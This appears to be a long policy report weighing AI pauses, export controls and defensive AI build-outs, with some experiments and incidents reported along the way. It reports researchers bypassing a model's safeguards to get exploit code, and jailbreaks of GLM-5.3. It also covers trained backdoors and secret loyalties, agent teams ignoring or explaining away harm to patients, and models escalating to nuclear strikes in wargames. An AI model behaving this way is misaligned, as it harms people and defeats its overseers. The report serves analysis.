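|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 months |

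These estimates use different tests, so small differences between them mean little. They show no clear trend since late 2025 in the gap in general ability, but the gap in cybersecurity may have narrowed somewhat.

Computing power alone would predict a much longer lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold shortage, roughly the present gap by Rhodium's estimate, is equivalent to

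$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 2.5} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

of growth. Chinese companies therefore have about as much computing power as the United States had two years ago, but their best models match American ones from only a few months ago.

More efficient training explains part of the difference. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips whose connections to one another Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the work to cope with this. The controls gave the company a reason to do so, but it might have done so anyway to save money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money.

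DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too. Such efficiency gains may not help China catch up, but they make a treaty based on counting chips harder to enforce.

Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as the three ways Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones, and reports that the American government and AI companies moved against all three in November 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published that month, gives a possible future gap of up to nine months in a headline. If the gap grows to nine months during 2027, that will be good evidence that these three methods had kept it small.

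The best current estimate is that the controls have widened the gap in computing power and probably kept the gap in models from closing. The second judgement is less certain because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls.

Export controls may also have affected how Chinese companies release their models. Moonshot AI stopped accepting subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the model's weights was practical because other companies could then run it on their own chips. If export controls contributed to Moonshot's shortage, they gave it another reason to publish the weights, which can't be recalled once released. Companies also publish models for other reasons, as Meta did in the United States, where chips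 were plentiful.

### Why a three-month lag is not the length of a pause

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months, because Chinese companies were about that far behind. Raschka's figure measures something different, so it does not show that a halt would now gain three months.

Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December because no better open model had come out since. The measure leaves out models that companies have built but not released. It also compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's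 Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice Kimi's 93.

The benefit of a halt depends on how fast the follower moves afterwards. Let $T$ be the time the leader would need at full speed to build a dangerous system, $L$ the follower's lag, and $s$ the follower's speed after the leader stops, as a fraction of the leader's former speed. The halt delays the dangerous system by

$$\frac{T+L}{s} - T.$$

Suppose $T$ is 18 months and $L$ is three months. If the follower matches the leader's old speed ($s = 1$), the halt delays the dangerous system by three months. If the follower moves at half that speed, because it has fewer chips and nobody left to copy, the delay is 24 months. If chips and researchers move to the follower and raise its speed to 1.2 times the leader's old speed, the dangerous system arrives half a month earlier than without the halt.

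Export controls and limits on distillation lower $s$, while displacement raises it. MIRI takes displacement seriously, noting that even a few experienced researchers could greatly help a country outside a treaty. Its proposal would therefore forbid treaty members and their citizens from assisting banned research anywhere, and would deny chips to non-members.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

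In June 2026 an order from the American government led Anthropic to take a leading AI model offline worldwide. The company had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

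The order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A senior official quoted by Lawrence in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also blamed the company's response to the concerns.

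The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The order did little to remove the specific danger. Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders can repeat the test. Anyone who wanted a model that could do this could have used a rival's throughout the suspension.

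The rivals' models already existed, which weakens Amir's reading of the episode as evidence that capability migrates. The order restricted the use of a finished model for less than three weeks, which is too short to show whether a longer halt would move research to another company or country. The episode does show that a single department can shut down a leading model within hours without publicly giving its reasons. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) treats the controls as unprecedented. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law. An AI treaty would need such a process too, because the power to shut down a model this quickly is useful in an emergency but easy to abuse.

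### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because of concerns about privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, but users quickly got around the block. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after making changes.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used the ban as a natural experiment, because it was sudden and applied only in Italy. The paper compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and network data also showed increased use of tools that disguise a user's location or get around blocks.

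Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study of more than 36,000 programmers found that less experienced ones briefly produced more during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The evidence that people evaded the ban is therefore more convincing than the claim that it halved their output.

Users could evade this ban by disguising their location because the service was still running abroad. That would not have worked for Anthropic's customers in June 2026, because the company had switched its models off everywhere. Neither case is much evidence about training a new model, which requires thousands of chips that a developer cannot get by disguising its location.

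### Whether exemptions move work to the military

Restrictions on AI often exempt national security. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Bostrom lists such exemptions among the dangers of a pause, because they might move AI development into the armed forces.

There is little direct evidence that companies have moved to military work to escape the EU AI Act, which exempts military AI. They have little reason to, because the Act mainly regulates how they build and sell AI and does not stop them from developing it for civilian customers. The exemption would be much more attractive under a ban on training AI for civilian use.

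The nuclear safeguards system contains a similar exemption. Since the early 1970s, its standard agreement has let countries without nuclear weapons remove nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. An exemption attracts work only when someone wants to use it and has the means, and for about 50 years no country used this one, partly because nuclear submarines are expensive and difficult to build.

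Armed forces want advanced AI, but private companies have the chips and most of the expertise. If a ban on civilian training exempted the military, the most likely result might be that the same companies would continue the same work under secret contracts. Their engineers would be no less careful than before, but outsiders would find it much harder to check their work. A treaty can avoid this by applying the same limits to military data centres, although inspectors would have more trouble getting into them.

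### Agreements that might reduce displacement

If all the main developers accept the same limits, restricted AI work has fewer places to move. In September 2026, leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

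Shared duties of this kind make it harder for one American company to gain an advantage by neglecting safety. But they do not bind the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models, and a company can pass an audit without slowing its AI development.

After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the US government had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements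 released after the talks.

The two governments have announced no joint limit on training or chips and no inspection system. Their talks suggest they are willing to discuss the problem, and a channel for reporting incidents could prevent a misunderstanding, but nothing in the talks yet reduces displacement.

The American chip controls could help or hinder a future agreement. Rhodium Group says some supporters of slowing AI also want strict controls, because they think the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. But China may see the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and become less willing to accept inspections. The controls do not make talks impossible, since Trump's meeting in Shenzhen went ahead even though the United States had issued its rule on rented chips only days before he left.

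MIRI argues that a coalition including the United States and China could prevent most displacement of AI development to other countries, because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most powerful ones in a few factories, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The export controls lend some support to this argument. If China is still about four years behind in chips despite its huge economy and strong government backing, a smaller country outside a treaty would have much more difficulty. But governments would have to enforce the treaty better than the United States enforced its rules on renting and smuggling chips.

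### Whether the work moves to less careful developers

A restriction can reduce risk even if some of the restricted work moves elsewhere. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the work moves and each unit of it is $k$ times as dangerous there. The risk from this work falls as long as $mk < 1$. If a third of the work moves, it would have to be more than three times as dangerous there for the restriction to increase the risk.

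The strongest evidence of lower caution concerns one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai. The safety organisation SaferAI found that its GLM-5.2 model refused none of the hazardous cyber and biology tasks in a test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against the safeguarded Claude models tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but SaferAI's result is consistent with theirs.

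These tests measure only protection against misuse. They do not show whether Zhipu would be more careless than an American company about building a system that might escape human control. Part of the difference comes from publishing the weights, since users can remove the safeguards from any model they download, whichever country it comes from.

American restrictions also did not move this work to Zhipu. The company was founded in 2019, before the chip controls began, and it kept improving its models after the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. The risk from a dangerous model that Zhipu would have built without the restrictions therefore belongs in the baseline.

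Other restrictions had different effects on the safeguards in use. Italians who disguised their location to keep using ChatGPT had the same safeguards as before. Anthropic's customers in June 2026 could turn to OpenAI, which had its own safeguards, or to a Chinese open-weight model, which might have had almost none. Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia or Singapore were as careful there as they would have been at home, but the extra computing power let them build more capable models.

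## What tests and incidents show about AI used for defence

Restrictions on AI don't stop everyone, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Supporters of a defensive build-out therefore want to make the world harder to attack, no matter who has dangerous AI. They would give much of the work to AI systems, which can search software for flaws and watch networks for intruders. Some plans would also have AI operate weapons.

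### The case for building defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of this idea d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). He wants people to speed up technology, especially technology that helps defenders more than attackers. He also wants the defences to work without putting one authority in charge of everyone. As a fallback, he suggests a capability that could cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two in an emergency.

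Other supporters see a build-out mainly as a way to avoid tyranny. They compare advanced AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and governments and companies that live on AI labour might neglect people in the same way. Supporters call this the intelligence curse. They think locking AI down would make it worse, because a few people would then control a technology everyone depended on. They also expect a large AI-assisted attack to make a lockdown popular, so they think anyone who values freedom should work hard to prevent one. Their proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light and using AI to remove flaws from old software.

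Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may gain the advantage before defenders catch up. Vaccines are one example. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new virus. If cases doubled every four days and nobody changed their behaviour, one infection would become more than 30 million in that time. Clean indoor air avoids this delay because it is in place before the attack. But governments can prepare only for attacks they can imagine, and a superintelligence might invent others.

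This reply concerns the existing risk that would remain despite the defences. The defences could also add new risk, and there is some evidence of how they might do so.

### A defender's access in the wrong hands

An AI system that protects a network needs access to it. Anyone who hijacks the system gains that access, and a misaligned system has it from the start.

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarises Binance's own investigation. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer,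 but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, a fake employer persuaded a second engineer to download malicious code as part of a job interview. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. They began the theft nine days later and kept moving money for nearly four hours.

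People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI is "making hacking so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The day after the theft, when Binance had not yet explained how the hackers got in, Sinkewicz (2026) reported a similar warning in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that only the use of the victim's own AI was new, and that none of the other steps required an AI model.

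Binance's account fits Segal's view better. *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) has a misleading headline about what happened in June. The engineer wanted an AI coding tool but clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of an ordinary programming tool. The role of the internal AI tool in October is less clear. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) begins by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but its detailed timeline says only that the tool helped them reach two computers. They used stolen credentials and a malicious script for the rest of the attack. Press accounts do not explain what the tool was for, or whether the hackers could have succeeded without it.

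The theft therefore shows that attackers can use a company's own AI against it, but not that they needed the AI to succeed. Nothing suggests that the tool was defensive, either. A defensive tool might be a better target because it needs such broad access. Binance has responded by investing more in AI that detects attacks.

Giving one defensive AI access to many systems can increase the risk of catastrophe even if the average number of systems hijacked stays the same. In a hypothetical case, suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a separate defensive AI with a 1% yearly chance of being hijacked. Attackers would take over ten hospitals a year on average. If one shared AI with the same 1% chance protected all 1,000, the average would still be ten, but each year attackers would take over either none or all of them. A society can recover from losing ten hospitals much more easily than from losing all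 1,000.

### Teams of AI agents that overlook a danger

A large build-out would use many AI agents, and their owners might expect them to catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would raise the average cost to at least $1,445.

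Srinivasan and colleagues gave this job to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times. In a second task, agents chose 50 news articles to recommend and had to weigh the number of views against the amount of misinformation. The table shows how far the teams scored below single agents on safety.

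| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer cannot predict how a team will behave by testing its members separately, or by testing the team on a different task.

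Teams did worse than single agents in the sepsis task mainly because of diffusion of responsibility. Team members concentrated on their own parts of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole program on real data. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across all the models, single agents scored an estimated 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

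The agents stayed within their assigned tasks, which is usually what developers want, and no one was assigned to protect the patients. The result resembles Scott Sagan's warning that guards may shirk when there are more of them, although these agents were not shirking.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the safety gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. This made teams about as safe as single agents in the sepsis task. In the news task it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap.

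This remedy could bring back the danger of wide access, because attackers would most want to hijack a safety lead that can change everything. Defenders may have to choose between a team where nobody takes responsibility and one with a single very powerful member.

The experiment had no attackers, tested only Claude models, and used the same model for every member of a team. It also treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. The experiment is good evidence that safe agents can form a less safe team, but weak evidence about how often defensive teams would fail.

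### Force that needs no human cooperation

Defensive AI that does exactly what its owner wants could also be dangerous, because the owner might use it to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how this could happen once AI surpasses human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. The report analyses possible mechanisms and contains no experiments.

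Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove the protection that comes from soldiers and officials who can refuse orders:

- AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey the chain of command even when an order is illegal.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. Someone at an AI company might train a system to serve them while it appears to serve its users, and armed forces might then deploy it. If the system helped to build later models, it could pass its loyalty on to them.
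- A few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. The leaders of an AI project could use millions of copies to plan a coup or hack military equipment before anyone else had comparable help.

Building up AI defences could supply the means for all three. Governments would have a respectable reason to buy automated forces, and an AI company would have a respectable reason to restrict its most powerful hacking system to trusted defenders.

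Suppose a coup needs the support of 20 commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If AI systems that are certain to obey replace 15 of them, the chance that the other five all obey is about 33%. The true figures would differ because real commanders watch what others do and tend to join the side they expect to win. The AI systems could make the coup look like the winning side from the start.

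Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems could have secret loyalties. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to behave badly under certain conditions, and the hidden behaviour survived ordinary safety training. Nobody has shown that a secret loyalty could survive the checks an army might make, or guide an AI through a long, complicated plot.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order, and inspecting them for hidden loyalties. They also recommend sharing the most powerful capabilities among several groups that can check one another. These measures would keep some of the protection we now have because people can refuse to take part in a coup. But a military AI that judges whether orders are lawful might refuse a lawful order during an attack, so commanders will have reasons to remove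 this check.

### When defence looks like preparation for attack

A country that builds up its defences can frighten its rivals. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country that could block retaliation might feel safe striking first. AI could cause similar fears, since a system that finds flaws in a country's own software can find them in a rival's. If the rival responds with its own build-up, both sides end up less secure.

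*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested five language models in wargames. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races even in the peaceful scenario. A few games ended in nuclear strikes. The models often justified their choices as deterrence, but a build-up meant to deter can lead to war.

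Those models are now several generations old, and later results vary. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended less escalation than several others, which suggests that the choice of model and its training matter considerably.

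In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced a move and then chose its actual move, which could be different. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. Threats usually led the opponent to escalate rather than back down. No model surrendered or made a concession, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive as a stated deadline approached.

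These figures do not estimate what AI would do in a real crisis. A model playing a leader in a written game may treat it as fiction, and a game about a nuclear crisis makes nuclear moves more likely. There were only 21 games, and none of the three models is among the strongest at the end of 2026. Governments also do not plan to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them.

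The wargames are more relevant to AI that advises leaders or responds to attacks below the nuclear level, where people may have little time to overrule it. Officers had a few minutes to doubt their computers during the false alarms of the Cold War, but a system that answers a cyberattack within seconds leaves no such time. None of these experiments directly tests whether one country's defensive AI makes a rival more likely to attack. The arms races in Rivera and colleagues' peaceful scenario come closest, but those involved AI on every side.

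### Proofs that add little new power

Some AI defences avoid most of these dangers. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared pieces of code that many programs use. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Claude's new proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

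Programmers normally look for flaws by running a program on a huge number of test inputs. This can find a crash but cannot rule one out. There are about $2^{80}$ inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need 38 million years to try them all. A proof covers every input at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 test programs built from the libraries, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

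People can trust the result without trusting Claude, because a separate program checks every step of the proof. A hijacked or misaligned AI could not get a false proof accepted unless the checker had a flaw or people had asked the AI to prove the wrong thing. Once the proof exists, the AI needs no further access to the software. The proof cannot be used to fire weapons, replace soldiers or watch citizens. It also does not threaten rival countries, which can use the same free library and get the same protection.

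The work carries some risk. Claude found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, and an attacker could exploit such flaws before everyone installed the fixes. The same skill would also help a hostile government that kept its discoveries secret. But AI systems already have this skill, so a project that fixes the flaws it finds makes the world safer.

The protection is also narrow. The proofs apply to code compiled for one type of chip, and another chip would need its own proof. They also rely on a simplified model of the computer. A library that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. Above all, the proofs would not have stopped the Binance theft, in which hackers deceived employees and stole credentials.

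### Which defences lower both risks

The contrast suggests judging a defence by the power it leaves in someone's hands as well as by the attacks it stops.

| Defence | Harm if hijacked or misaligned | Replaces people who could refuse orders? | Likely to alarm a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs for shared software | Very small | No | No |
| Cleaner indoor air and wastewater monitoring | Small | No | No |
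| AI that searches for software flaws | Large if the flaws stay secret | No | Yes, if the results stay secret |
| AI agents that control a company's network | Large | Partly | Rarely |
| Automated police or border forces | Very large | Yes | Yes |

The defences in the first two rows come closest to what Graham and Wiener called risk-superior moves. They reduce the danger from misuse and weaken the argument for mass surveillance or a single authority, because no one needs to watch for attacks that cannot succeed. AI that searches for flaws belongs in the same group if its owners promptly report the flaws to the people who can fix them.

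Defences that add little power may also stop fewer attacks. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic attack is 10%. Powerful AI agents would reduce it to 3% but add a 5% risk of their own, while proofs, clean air and similar measures would reduce it only to 6% and add 0.1%. The total risk is then about 7.9% with the agents and 6.1% with the safer measures. If the original risk is 40%, and each option reduces it by the same proportion as before and adds the same risk, the totals become about 16% and 24%, and the agents are the better choice.

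People who expect fast and severe attacks therefore have a reason to accept more dangerous defences, but they can still limit what those defences may do. An AI defending a network might disconnect a suspicious computer by itself but need two people to approve any change to its own permissions. A border system might track intruders but fire only when a human orders it to. Such limits slow the response, so they suit defences where a delay of a few minutes is tolerable. They protect people only if commanders cannot switch the limits off in an emergency.

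## Expert surveys and forecasts, and what they do to the score

Wargames and break-ins can show how a safeguard might fail, but they don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate the risk, so analysts have to rely on expert opinion. Very few people have estimated the danger from a safeguard that works, though many have estimated the danger from AI.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Alexander Saeri and colleagues used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

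Experts rated only the kinds of AI risk they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe that experts assigned to the risks most relevant here.

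| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive racing | 17% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 14% to 17% | 5% to 10% |

The order of the risks means little because the margins of error overlap (17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for power centralisation). The change between the columns is more informative. The experts expected pragmatic efforts to cut the risk from racing by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Worldwide coordination would help most with racing, which ordinary measures already handle better, and it might concentrate power.

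However, the 18% covers more than lasting tyranny, because the study's definition of power centralisation includes economic inequality, and its scale puts "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether efforts to reduce these risks would create new ones.

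A smaller survey found a similar concern about power. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 European AI specialists on risks to democratic societies, and 55% were especially concerned about concentration of power, more than about any other risk.

### Estimates of extinction from AI

Longer-term estimates depend heavily on who answers and what exactly the question is.

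| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | About 0.4% |
| Specialists in the same tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment caused by AI | Next 100 years | 5% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By 2120 | 10% |

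Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events a few months or years away. The figures for groups are medians. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, also shows how much wording matters. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way was 5%. Some of the researchers were instead asked only about cases that result from humans being unable to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though that question covers fewer cases.

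Individual estimates vary even more. Aird's (2020) database includes probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI between 0.05% and 50%. Aird warns that the estimates are unlikely to be independent, because many of the people who made them had read or talked to one another. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, said of his numbers, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

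These figures also have to use the same assumptions as the baseline risk $P_0$. Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe from all causes assumes that people will start to take the dangers more seriously. If they carry on as now, he puts the risk at about one in three. The Delphi experts' figures for misaligned AI under these two assumptions differ by a similar factor. If a treaty failed, governments would presumably still take some ordinary precautions, so the right baseline lies between the two figures.

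### Forecasts of tyranny and lock-in

Caplan's 2008 chapter contains the best-known estimate of lasting tyranny, a 5% chance that a totalitarian world state will emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand more. He also estimates the chance under particular conditions.

| Condition over the next thousand years | Chance of lasting world totalitarianism |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
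| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| No condition | 5% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The 5% and the 25% are consistent only if Caplan thought a single world government had at most a 20% chance of forming. The 25% probably overstates the danger of a world government that free countries create by agreement, because it also covers cases where a totalitarian state unifies the world by conquest.

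Other published judgements are vaguer. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who shares Caplan's fear of world government, guessed that the chance of a world government becoming totalitarian within a century or two was "far less than 50%". 80,000 Hours considers the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually. But Caplan's estimate was for a regime that lasts a thousand years, so he and 80,000 Hours may disagree less than they appear to.

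MacAskill's forecast covers lock-in of every kind. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, he writes that he expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ, so he expects events this century to settle a good deal of how well the future goes.

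This forecast is hard to convert into a risk of tyranny. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with even chances. The variance shrinks by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely. It shrinks by the same amount if this century is certain to move the chance of a good future from 50% to either 79% or 21%. The forecast also covers cases where a good outcome becomes secure, and it does not separate a world with a treaty from one without.

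### The chance of a long pause

One critic of a long AI pause estimated in 2023 that society had a 10% to 50% chance of imposing one. He defined a long pause as legal restrictions that hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. As precedents, he cited the 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, which scientists soon ended, and Germany's three-month suspension of some nuclear reactors in 2011, which became part of a complete phase-out.

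Three years later, no such restrictions exist. This does not refute the forecast, which has no deadline, but it is a reason to lower it somewhat. If the chance was 30% in 2023, spread evenly over the following ten years, three years without a pause would reduce it to about 23%. But the idea has gained support, and even some heads of AI companies now favour slowing down. The lower half of the critic's range seems more plausible today, though the evidence does not rule out the upper half.

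### Break-even points for coordination

Suppose that coordination would remove a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, but only through a world government with Caplan's 25% risk of lasting tyranny. If all of that risk is new, the benefit and the harm are equal when

$$0.10 = 0.25\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = 0.4.$$

The world government is worth having only if the tyranny would be less than 0.4 times as bad as the AI catastrophe. That is below the range of 0.5 to 2 that seemed plausible when extreme suffering was set aside, so on these numbers the world government would add more expected harm than it prevents.

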